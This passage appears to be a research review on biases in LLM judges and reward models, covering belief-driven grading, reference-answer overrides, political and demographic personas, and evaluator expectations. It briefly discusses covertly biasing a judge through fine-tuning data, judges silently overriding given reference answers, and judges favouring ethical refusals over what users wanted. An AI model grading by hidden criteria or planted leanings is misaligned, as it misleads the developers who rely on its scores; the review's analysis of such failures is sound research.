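| | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,002 | 836 |
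| Passes through the documents | 40 | 500 |
| What the training changed | A small set of added weights | All the model's weights |
| Average change for claims that fit the documents | +1.18 to +1.20 | +1.32 |
| Average change for claims or arguments that contradict them | −1.04 to −1.10 | −1.73 |

Ratings moved in the direction of the training in both versions, some by a lot. "Soriel Anvik is smart" went from 1 to 6 after the praise, and "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" went from 1 to 7 after the criticism.

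These examples exaggerate the effect. Before any training on Anvik, the model gave "Soriel Anvik is smart" a 1 and "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" a 7, although neither sentence offers any evidence. Its ratings were erratic to begin with, and a rating that starts at 1 or 7 can move in only one direction. The average changes of 1.0 to 1.7 points are a better measure of the effect. They are still substantial, about as large as many of the gaps in the first table.

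The experiment is good evidence that training on a belief can change a judge's ratings, but it only partly answers the objection. A person who had read a thousand documents praising a stranger would have good reason to think him smart. If a model gives higher marks to whatever it has learned to treat as true, it will favour accurate claims about bleach and invented claims about Anvik for the same reason. Whether it is a mistake for ratings to follow what the model has learned depends on what the judge was supposed to grade.

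The training also involved 500 passes through 836 documents, or 418,000 readings in total. The effect was already present after 100 passes and stayed stable up to 500, but a company adapting a model to its own documents would usually make only a few passes. Zahraei and colleagues warn that someone could covertly bias a judge towards a company or politician with even a small amount of data. Their experiment used few documents, but repeated them so many times that it is weak evidence for this warning.

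The result comes from one model with 7 billion parameters, so how far it applies to other models is also unclear. Training on so much praise might have made the model rate everybody more favourably. Ratings of a second invented person, absent from the documents, would show whether the change was specific to Anvik.

### Fact-checks, essays and debates

Because persuasiveness is a vague criterion, Zahraei and colleagues repeated the test on three other tasks, with seven models and 200 claims. In the fact-checking task, the judge was given an authoritative document supporting a claim that contradicted the beliefs it acquired in training. In the essay task, it graded well-written essays with the same structure but opposite conclusions. In the debate task, two speakers argued opposite sides using the same speech structure, and each side appeared in both positions. The table shows four judges.

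| Judge | Fact-checking: beliefs prevailed over the document | Essays: penalty for the unwelcome conclusion | Debates: advantage of the true side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 19% | 0.76 | 0.36 |

The fact-checking figures are for misinformation, and the other two columns give figures in points for harmful claims. The effect appears in every cell, but its size in one task doesn't reliably predict its size in another. Llama-3.1-8B almost always went against the document but barely penalised the essays. A developer who has checked a judge on one task can't assume the result applies to another.

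Asking for an explanation sometimes made the gap much larger. OLMo's preference for the true side in debates rose from 0.36 points to 2.86 when the prompt asked for explicit reasoning, and its explanations cited factual accuracy instead of rhetorical structure. Across all the tasks, though, asking for reasoning increased the gap in only 40% of conditions.

### When a judge should use what it knows

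It is debatable how many of these results are errors. A fact-checker who is asked whether bleach cures COVID-19 should distrust a document saying that it does. Her distrust is a mistake only if she was asked whether the document supports the claim. Whether the debate result is an error also depends on the purpose of the debate. The judge of a school debating contest should ignore which side is true, but in the debates that Irving and Askell had in mind, the judge's job is to find the right answer, so the designers want the judge to prefer the true side.

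The essay task is a clearer case if the grade is for writing, because the 3.4 points a marker takes off for the conclusion don't reflect the quality of the writing.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish judgement errors from judgement biases. A judge makes an error if it lacks the knowledge to assess an answer properly, for example if it prefers a response stating that the square root of 36 is 7. It has a bias if something irrelevant to the task changes its verdict while the quality of the answer stays the same. On this definition, the same belief can be essential knowledge in one task and a source of bias in another. Their benchmark covers 12 biases, such as favouring long or confident answers, but does not cover favouring answers that agree with the judge's own beliefs.

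Grading against a reference answer is the clearest case in which a judge should put its own knowledge aside. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four datasets and replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one. If the reference answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the replacement might be another goalkeeper (Jens Lehmann) or a random name from the same dataset. The judge then marked two candidate answers, one that matched the replacement and one that matched the original. A judge that followed the reference would be right every time, one that relied only on its own knowledge would always be wrong, and one that rejected everything would be right half the time.

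The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions that produced some of the largest drops. Each cell gives the result with the original reference, then with the replacement.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
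| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

The drops were especially large for answers that matched the replacement reference, which judges often rejected despite the match. Random replacements caused larger drops than plausible ones, perhaps because many were absurd and the judge assumed the reference was a mistake. Plausible replacements are a cleaner test of belief, and GPT-4o still lost 22 points on them.

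Other results also suggest that the judges' knowledge is the cause. Judges departed from the reference more often when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and more often on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. In a test that is harder to interpret, Lee and colleagues picked questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the dataset's, and used the judge's answer as the replacement. The judge was about equally accurate with either reference. Lee and colleagues infer that judges can follow the instructions when the reference matches their own answer. But if beliefs had a strong effect, the judge should have been less accurate with the original reference, which it disagreed with. The judge may have had only weak beliefs about the questions it got wrong.

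More forceful instructions helped GPT-4o somewhat, reducing the drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the drop for plausible replacements in all four datasets but increased it for random ones in three, including SciQ, where it grew to 66.2 points.

Reference answers can be wrong or out of date, so ignoring them is not always harmful. But when a judge corrects them silently, nobody can tell which answers it graded by the reference and which by its own beliefs. It would be better for the judge to grade by the reference and separately report any references that seem wrong.

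Some beliefs that LLM judges acquire in training concern values, for which there is no reference answer. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared how LLM judges and human users rated refusals. The judges rated ethical refusals, such as "I can't help with that because it may be harmful", significantly higher than users did. There was no such difference for technical refusals, such as when a model lacks real-time data. General leniency towards refusals would have raised the judges' ratings of both kinds. The judges may value caution more than users do, although users who want an answer also have a reason to mark down a refusal, whatever their values.

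### Do stronger judges have the same problem?

Zahraei and colleagues mostly tested small models, and even GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 are well behind the strongest judges of late 2026. Nobody seems to have run ConvinceQA on those stronger judges yet. The best available evidence, from related tasks, suggests that models trained to reason at length do much better.

The problem had nearly disappeared in some of the models Lee and colleagues tested. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of their eight comparisons. On SciQ with random replacements, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B, which works through a question before it answers, lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. Size alone didn't help, however, and Lee and colleagues stress that the problem persists in larger models.

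Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested a similar skill with 160 syllogisms. Fourteen models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from two premises, regardless of what they knew about the world. For instance, the premises that all flowers need water and that roses need water don't imply that roses are flowers, even though they are. Poddar and colleagues define belief bias as accuracy when logic and plausibility agree minus accuracy when they conflict. The bias was as high as 46.9 percentage points, but below 2 points for the best models.

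The high figures are not reliable. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, which left far more invalid syllogisms in the set where logic and belief agree than in the set where they conflict. By their published counts, 64 of the 82 syllogisms without a conflict are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 with a conflict. A model that called every syllogism invalid would therefore get a belief bias of 52 points without using any beliefs. The low figures are more informative, because a model can't get a low figure by calling every syllogism invalid, and the best models also reasoned accurately.

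Studies of other biases suggest the same. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges were more consistent with a thinking mode than without one when irrelevant features of an answer changed. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the weakest judge changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the strongest ones changed 12% to 15%. *DERELAB* (2026) is closer to the subject of beliefs, though its models revised their own conclusions instead of grading anyone else's. The models showed confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, and a thinking mode suppressed it.

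The strongest current judges would therefore probably show smaller gaps than those in Zahraei and colleagues' tables, but it is hard to guess how much smaller. A reference answer tells the judge exactly what counts as correct, whereas a persuasiveness scale leaves a lot to interpretation, and a good reasoner could still decide that true claims are more persuasive.

### Reward models

Reward models, which learn from raters' choices, grade outputs too, and their leanings can pass to the models that developers train with them.

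Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, gave reward models 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three public reward models they tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The difference varied by topic. Their regression coefficients add up to a lead of about 1.4 points for left-leaning statements on climate change and about 0.1 points for right-leaning statements on taxation.

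People's preferences might explain this, so Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets of scientific and everyday facts, removed the little political content they found, and trained models of three sizes on each. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the models still favoured the left-leaning statements. Simple word patterns didn't explain most of the results, and the cause remains unknown.

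One possibility is that the left-leaning statements were more often accurate on topics such as climate change. Another is that they were better written. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models argue more convincingly for positions that match their prior beliefs. Fulay and colleagues had asked for statements of similar style and length, but the statements could still have differed in how well they were argued.

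In *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), seven reward models scored the possible answers to 493 survey questions. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models' answers were closest to those of people from the South and people with less formal education. Ranking the groups by how closely they matched each model produced fairly similar orders across models (average correlation 0.67). Prompts that asked the models to take a group's perspective didn't overcome these differences.

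The result seems to conflict with a left-wing lean, but the method may explain part of it. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the percentages come out nearly equal, so they look most like the views of groups whose members disagree among themselves and least like those of groups with strong, uniform opinions. Consistent with this explanation, groups with more extreme political ideologies matched the models poorly.

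Some of a reward model's leanings come from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every one-word answer in their vocabularies. Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever.

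The same difference appeared in the language models before anyone had turned them into reward models. To compare two language models, Christian and colleagues treated one as if it were the result of training the other with rewards. The implied reward for an answer y to a prompt x is:

r(x, y) = c(x) + β · log [π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two models give the answer, β is a positive constant, and c(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. An answer gets a high implied reward if the second model is much more likely to produce it than the first. Very unlikely answers can distort the ratio of the two probabilities, so Christian and colleagues weighted its logarithm by the answer's average probability under the two models. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" had the highest score of any word and "Love" the lowest. "Freedom"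 scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried.

They then trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings so that only the starting model differed. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but never closed. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap, but the same number did not close the gap between models built on Alibaba's Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma. Another team's reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

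One-word answers are very different from the texts that reward models usually grade, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" reflects values rather than a belief about facts. It may well have no noticeable effect on the score of a cooking recipe. But when two answers are about equally good and express different values, a developer's choice of base model may determine which gets the higher reward, even if the human ratings used for training are the same.

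## LLM judges instructed to hold a political or social view

A persona prompt of a sentence or two can assign an LLM judge a political or social view without retraining it. The same judge can then grade the same answer once as a conservative and once as a liberal, with no memory of the first grade. A human evaluator can't swap her convictions for someone else's, and she would remember her first grade.

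Any consistent difference in the grades must come from the persona, but it is less clear what that difference shows about real conservatives and liberals.

### Personas from the corners of a political map

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested whether personas change how models label hateful content. They had six open models take the Political Compass Test in the role of each of 200,000 personas, which were short descriptions of fictional people. The 62-question test places respondents on two axes, from economic left to right and from socially libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, the researchers then picked 100 extreme and consistent personas from each corner of this map, plus 200 from the far economic left and 200 from the far economic right.

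Each persona's politics were measured by the answers the model gave when playing that person. The descriptions may also differ in other ways, such as occupation, so the personas are not minimal pairs. Each model has its own set of extreme personas, so a difference between two models may come partly from the personas chosen for them.

Three of the models labelled 10,000 texts as hateful or not, and three that can read images labelled 458 memes. The models were moderating online content rather than grading chatbot answers, but the two tasks are much the same for a judge. The table shows percentages.

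| Judge | Accuracy, no persona | Accuracy, average persona | Flagged: authoritarian right | Flagged: authoritarian left | Flagged: libertarian right | Flagged: libertarian left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.4 | 78.7 | 28.9 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.0 | 78.3 | 31.5 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.8 | 81.3 | 29.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| Idefics3-8B (memes) | 61.6 | 61.2 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 12.9 |
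| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (memes) | 63.8 | 57.3 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (memes) | 72.1 | 71.0 | 48.6 | 48.1 | 45.1 | 53.2 |

In Civelli and colleagues' study, personas hardly changed the accuracy of five of the six models, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell by 6.5 points. With a persona, it labelled nearly every meme harmless and caught fewer than one in ten of the hateful ones. Civelli and colleagues nonetheless call the changes negligible for all six models.

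The share of content flagged depended on the persona's politics. Libertarian-left personas flagged the most in five of the six models. Civelli and colleagues also say that libertarian personas generally flag more than authoritarian ones, but this pattern is less consistent, since libertarian-right personas flagged less than authoritarian-right ones in both 32B Qwen models.

### How accuracy can stay the same while the labels change

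The figures for Llama-3.1-70B show how both results can be true. The model's published precision, recall and flagging rates imply that about 218 of every 1,000 texts were labelled hateful in the dataset. The rest of the confusion table can be calculated from the same figures.

| Per 1,000 texts | Authoritarian right | Libertarian left |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful and flagged | 161 | 182 |
| Hateful but missed | 57 | 36 |
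| Harmless but flagged | 154 | 185 |
| Harmless and passed | 628 | 597 |
| Total flagged | 315 | 367 |
| Total correct | 789 | 779 |

The libertarian-left personas flagged 52 more texts, of which 21 were hateful and 31 were harmless. The extra correct flags offset most of the extra incorrect ones, so accuracy fell by only one percentage point. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably consider the two versions interchangeable, although the difference would matter to people whose harmless posts were removed.

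In a signal detection analysis of these counts, the libertarian-left personas were, if anything, slightly better than the authoritarian-right personas at telling hateful texts from harmless ones (d′ = 1.69 versus 1.49). But they had a lower threshold for flagging texts (c = −0.13 versus 0.11). They were less accurate because most texts were harmless and the low threshold produced many false alarms.

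### Attacks on the persona's own side

A lower threshold for flagging affects all content alike, so Civelli and colleagues looked for favouritism by having the three text models classify 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. The dataset labels all of these posts as hateful, so an unbiased judge should flag attacks on either side equally often. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often left-wing personas flagged an attack than right-wing personas did.

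| Judge | Attacks on left-wingers | Attacks on right-wingers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +18.5 | +14.1 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.3 | −6.3 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +19.8 | −12.8 | 32.6 |

Subtracting one column from the other removes any general harshness. In the smallest model, left-wing personas were harsher about everything and favoured their own side only slightly. In the two larger models, each side's personas were more likely to flag attacks on their own side. The pattern was similar for attacks on liberals, communists, Republicans and other groups.

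Civelli and colleagues suggest that larger models take on an ideology more fully. They tested only three models from two families, so this is a guess, and the larger models' personas may instead have been more extreme. The test also included no harmless political posts, so it can't show whether personas see insults against their own side where there are none.

### Does an assigned belief work like a human one?

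The personas seem to judge text as people do in some respects. Right-wing personas flagged less text as hateful, and conservative raters in Sap and colleagues' research similarly rated anti-Black posts as less toxic.

The direction of the effect can also reverse when the task changes, as it does for people. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. Each juror had a profile with an ideology score from −5 (most conservative) to 5 (most liberal). Conservative jurors gave the most severe verdicts, followed by neutral and then liberal jurors. Wu notes that studies of human juries have found the same tendency among conservatives.

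But the profiles may have acted as instructions to the models. One profile describes a liberal juror as "likely to emphasize defendant rights". A model that follows this as an instruction will be lenient, and its verdicts will resemble those of liberal jurors whether or not it weighs evidence as they do.

A better test is whether a model responds as people do when an experimenter changes their motives. Pate and colleagues tested this by replicating four studies of political opinion with models, using no personas in their main experiments. In one of the original studies, people read about a 2007 energy law. Some expected to justify their choice of party later, which gave them a directional goal, and others expected to justify their opinion of the law, which gave them an accuracy goal. The directional goal made people agree more with their party.

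Pate and colleagues generated 3,574 responses per model and compared them with responses from 8,558 human participants, checking whether the models' average opinions rose and fell with the human averages across conditions. In the energy study, the rank correlations between model and human averages ranged from −0.03 to 0.53. In a study of tax cuts and education policy, none was above 0.22. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in the analysis of opinions in all four studies.

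This is good evidence that models don't reproduce the human pattern by default, but weaker evidence about the effects of assigned beliefs. A model without a persona has no party loyalty, so there was little reason for a reminder about party to affect it as it affects people. Where the original results were divided by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats because models tend to lean left, but a model can give left-leaning answers without identifying with a party.

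One of the four studies, about fracking and carbon nanotubes, also tested personas. The personas specified party, ideology, age, race and income, in proportions that matched the original participants. Responses changed but still did not follow the human pattern, and all correlations were below 0.24.

That test could have detected only a strong resemblance. It had 12 conditions, and a correlation of 0.50 was not significant in the main experiment on the same topics. Pate and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dash and others that reported human-like motivated reasoning in models with personas, but they don't try to explain the disagreement. It seems that a persona can make a model favour one side, but that nobody has established whether the model does so for the same reasons people do.

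People's opinions of a policy correlated strongly with their ratings of the arguments for and against it, with correlations across conditions of 0.79 and 0.90 in the two studies that asked for both. The models' correlations were lower, from 0.19 to 0.77. Pate and colleagues treat the weaker correlations as inconsistency. They could also be an advantage in a judge of argument quality, which should be able to rate an argument highly without adopting its conclusion.

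### Demographic profiles and the people they describe

Personas are easier to check when real members of the group they describe have rated the same texts. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used 43,402 ratings by 971 people of the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. The researchers gave 23 open models the same texts, with or without a profile such as "woman" or "Black", and compared each model's answers with those of the matching group.

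Their measure uses the whole spread of ratings instead of the average. If p is the model's distribution over the five points of the scale and q is the group's, the similarity is:

s = 1 − EMD(p, q) / 4

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the probability moved multiplied by the number of scale points it travels. In one example, four women rated a comment about men who make laws about women's bodies. Two called it "not offensive at all", one "somewhat offensive" and one "very offensive". Llama 70B, told to answer as a woman, put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". The distance between its distribution and the women's ratings is 1.30, so s is 0.67. When the model was given a man's profile and compared with four men, s was 0.91.

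When the models were given no profile, their ratings were on average closest to those of white and college-educated raters. Part of the racial gap arises because fewer Black and Asian people rated each text, which makes the distributions of their ratings patchier. But some of the gap usually remained when Occhipinti and colleagues used equal numbers of raters from each group.

Profiles helped 10 of the 11 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. For the instruction-tuned models that people normally use as judges, the average effect was close to zero. Profiles improved their agreement with white raters, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree, but reduced it with Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees.

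The largest losses in similarity were on offensiveness. Telling a judge to answer as a Black rater lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074, which is like moving 30% of the probability one scale point in the wrong direction. The loss was 0.087 for Black women. No minority profile lowered similarity on politeness.

### Stereotype or bad starting point?

Occhipinti and colleagues attribute the losses to stereotyping. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 above the overall human average, but giving the judges the Black profile raised their scores by 0.080. Women's average score almost matched the overall average, but the woman profile raised the judges' scores by 0.039.

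Exaggeration can't fully explain why the profile does harm. A judge that started at the human average would be 0.052 from the Black raters' average, and a rise of 0.080 would reduce that gap to 0.028. The profile must do harm partly because many judges already rated offensiveness too high, or because it changes the shape of their distributions for the worse. Occhipinti and colleagues' results point to the first explanation. The more a profile raised a judge's offensiveness scores, the more the judge's agreement fell (correlation −0.93). On politeness, where the judges started too low, higher scores improved agreement.

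A judge's similarity to a group therefore depends both on how high the judge's ratings are overall and on how it represents that group. Comparing the judge's ratings under two profiles removes the effect of its overall rating level. The table shows differences in average rating, calculated from the published figures. Each cell gives the difference between two groups of people, then the difference between instruction-tuned judges' ratings under the two matching profiles.

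| Gap | Offensiveness | Politeness | Intimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus white | 0.070, then 0.106 | 0.029, then −0.048 | 0.043, then 0.047 |
| Asian minus white | 0.015, then 0.036 | −0.026, then −0.022 | −0.030, then 0.018 |
| Women minus men | −0.003, then 0.043 | −0.004, then −0.011 | 0.029, then 0.014 |

The judges' scores shifted in the right direction in six of nine cases, and in two of those the shift was also close to the right size. Occhipinti and colleagues cite politeness scores as an example of a shift in the wrong direction, because Asian raters gave below-average scores while the Asian profile raised the judges' scores. But the white profile raised them more, so the gap between the two profiles was about right.

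Several of the gaps between groups of human raters are so small that chance could have reversed them, which makes the judges look somewhat better than the stereotype explanation suggests. They are still not good enough to rely on. They exaggerated the racial gap in offensiveness ratings by about half and produced a gap between women and men that the human raters did not show.

### Adding more attributes

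*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested whether a fuller description of a human rater makes a model a better stand-in for that rater. It tried every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets, using five small models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the models' agreement with human ratings of toxicity, measured by weighted kappa.

| Judge | No attributes | Best combination | All eight |
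|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.230 | 0.271 (importance of religion) | 0.231 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.275 | 0.299 (LGBTQ status, race) | 0.258 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.157 | 0.294 (age, LGBTQ status, importance of religion) | 0.240 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.276 | 0.323 (LGBTQ status, politics) | 0.271 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 0.100 | None beat no attributes | 0.072 |

Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks with one to three attributes and then declines. They are right that using all eight was never best, but compared with using none, it significantly reduced agreement only for DeepSeek, and it significantly increased agreement for Qwen. Other tasks also had exceptions to the one-to-three peak. Llama did best with combinations of four or five attributes when identifying emotions, and DeepSeek did best with five when rating sentiment.

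Choosing the best combination also makes personas look more useful than they are. Eight attributes allow 255 combinations, and the best of these will usually beat the baseline by luck alone. The full set had only one chance to do well, while sets of three had 56. But luck would most often put the peak at four attributes, which allow 70 combinations, so it doesn't explain why the peak usually came with fewer than four. A developer should still test the winning combination on new ratings before using it.

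On politeness, four of the five models did best when given no attributes. Adding race reduced Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252 and DeepSeek's from 0.244 to 0.101. On offensiveness, race was the only attribute that significantly helped any model, raising Qwen's agreement from 0.205 to 0.256.

That last result seems to conflict with the damage that Occhipinti and colleagues found when they told judges a rater's race, especially since both studies took their offensiveness ratings from the same source. The studies used different models and measures, but the mix of raters may also matter. White people gave about 75% of the offensiveness ratings that Kamruzzaman and colleagues used, so a prompt could improve overall agreement while making the judge worse at representing Black raters.

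It is also hard to predict which attributes will help. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much an attribute influenced human ratings and how well a model performed when its prompt included that attribute. They compared as few as five attributes per task, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### Can a persona panel replace people?

One argument for persona panels is that they cost less than panels of people. Having 400 personas label 10,000 texts each produces four million labels, which took Civelli and colleagues about 25 hours of computing with their smaller models and up to 124 hours with the larger ones. No research budget would cover paying 400 people to read 10,000 texts each. Personas also allow causal tests that are impossible with people. Civelli and colleagues cite earlier research in which personas made a model's labels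 more varied, which could help a developer find texts that people might dispute.

Critics doubt that the variety in personas' judgements resembles real disagreement. Personas exaggerate some differences between groups and can hide differences within them. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how widely each model spread its probability over the five answers, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even spread. Base models averaged 0.92 and instruction-tuned models 0.27, so the instruction-tuned judges put most of their probability on one or two answers. A persona that always gave its group's majority answer would leave out the minority's views, such as those of the Black raters in the *DICES* dataset who did not call the lynching-tree reply unsafe.

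Even extreme political personas agree with one another a lot when they label ordinary texts. With Llama-3.1-70B, the average kappa was 0.84 between personas from different corners of the political map and 0.88 between personas from the same corner. Human raters of toxic text often agree far less, even when they aren't chosen for opposite politics. The personas disagreed more about political attacks, where agreement between corners fell to 0.41.

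Prompt wording is another source of variation. Carro and colleagues' debate judges followed an assigned belief to different degrees depending on how the researchers assigned it. Kamruzzaman and colleagues averaged their results over three versions of each prompt, which is sensible but hides how much the results differed between versions. A researcher could instead treat wording as a random effect, like raters and items, and report how much the result varies between wordings.

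A persona experiment can show how sensitive a judge is to its prompt. Civelli and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B flagged 367 texts per 1,000 with left-wing libertarian personas and 315 with right-wing authoritarian ones. This is useful to a company that lets customers write their own instructions for a moderation system, because a customer could change what the system removes without changing its accuracy much. The results don't show that people who are left-wing libertarians would flag about 17% more texts than people who are right-wing authoritarians. Testing that would require asking people with those views to judge the texts.

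A researcher who wants to use personas in place of human raters could ask a few hundred people from each group to rate a sample of the texts, then check whether the rating gaps between personas match those between groups. Adding more personas can't replace this check, because if a model misrepresents what conservatives find offensive, all of its conservative personas are likely to share the error.

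## What evaluators are told about a system, and what they think of AI

Human raters can be told that the chatbot they are about to use is the company's best, even though they can't be given a persona. Evaluators constantly encounter such expectation cues in marketing, leaderboards and the labels on texts. They also bring their own general opinions of AI.

### The same model with a different description

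Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, recruited 162 people in the United States and gave each of them one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. A landing page first gave the model's name, release year and capability scores. The page was accurate for a third of participants. Another third were "oversold", for example by a page describing GPT-5 when they were using GPT-3.5, and the rest were "undersold". Everyone then used the model for three tasks: recreating a picture, writing to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. The table shows participants' ratings of the model before they used it, with the difference between the oversold and undersold groups in standard deviations (d).

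| Rating before use | Oversold | Accurate | Undersold | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and easy to use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 | 0.43 |
| Intelligent (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 | 0.66 |

One sentence in the paper's description of the procedure places this first survey before the landing page. If that order is right, the page could not have caused the differences. The rest of the paper puts the page first, so the sentence is probably a mistake, but the result depends on the page having come first.

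After the tasks, participants whose page had oversold the system lowered their ratings, and those whose page had undersold it raised theirs. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap never fully closed, though their main results don't include a significance test of the remaining gap. They also found that ratings fell further the more the page had exaggerated. This would also happen if the page's effect were wearing off, so it isn't evidence that the effect lasts.

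The groups also used different models. Two thirds of the oversold participants had one of the weakest models, and two thirds of the undersold had one of the strongest. If oversold participants still gave higher ratings at the end, the description must have outweighed a real difference in quality. But the imbalance makes other results harder to interpret. For example, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages on the acronym task, which Morabito and colleagues attribute to the framing. People with a weak model may have to ask again more often regardless of the landing page. The 54 participants who used a middle-tier model, 18 in each group, would give a fairer comparison.

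GPT-5 scored the finished work. Scores rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each tier of model (p = 0.0006), while the description had no significant effect (0.14, p = 0.28). Morabito and colleagues conclude that quality depended only on the model's real capability. But the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations for the difference between oversold and undersold participants, so the description could have affected people's work as much as it affected their first impressions.

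The scores were also noisy. Three people rated a subsample of the work, and GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.30, about as well as their scores correlated with one another's. GPT-5 was therefore about as good a judge as another person, but neither was very good at judging this task. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the raters' was 0.48 for work done with Anthropic's models and only 0.18, not significantly different from zero, for work done with models from GPT-5's own family.

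This noise may help explain why the paper found almost no association between changes in people's impressions and the quality of their work (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on the two scales), but a strong one between those changes and whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50). Impressions and met expectations are both opinions held by the same person, while the quality of the work was measured by an unreliable score.

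Morabito and colleagues also say that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure expectation management at least as much as the model. Their experiment doesn't support such a strong claim, because each participant rated a single named model, whereas voters in a project like HUMAINE compare two anonymous ones. The concern is more applicable to satisfaction ratings that a company collects inside its own product, or to voters who recognise a model by its style.

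*From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) tested how expectations affect the judgements of people and LLMs in two experiments (N = 1,260). Statements that raised expectations led both to score suggestions of equal quality more favourably, although high expectations could instead have led people to mark down answers that disappointed them. Judgements were more distorted when the expectation was further from the real quality.

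### Labelling advice as human or AI

Telling readers that a text came from an AI system might lower their expectations. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) tested this with advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. The researchers used 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4, choosing those that earlier readers had found most human. Each participant rated five texts, all with the same label regardless of who had written them. The table shows average ratings of overall quality in the first experiment, which had 641 participants.

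| Real author | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, readers preferred GPT-4's advice under every label, and the label itself made no significant difference. They therefore ran a second experiment with 500 people, in which every page repeated the label next to an icon of a person or a robot. There, the AI label significantly lowered ratings of overall quality, from 3.91 to 3.60. That drop was about half the difference between GPT-4's advice and the human advice (4.05 against 3.46).

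Festor and colleagues describe the evidence for a bias against AI-labelled text as limited, partly because they counted only results with p below 0.01. In the second experiment, the label's effect had a p-value below 0.05 for overall quality and for all three kinds of empathy measured. In the first, average ratings were lower under the AI label than under the human one in all eight comparisons. The label seems to reduce ratings somewhat when readers notice it, but many did not. The researchers excluded 31% of participants in the first experiment and 19% in the second, mostly for failing to recall what they had been told. The results therefore describe attentive readers, and a label in ordinary use may have less effect.

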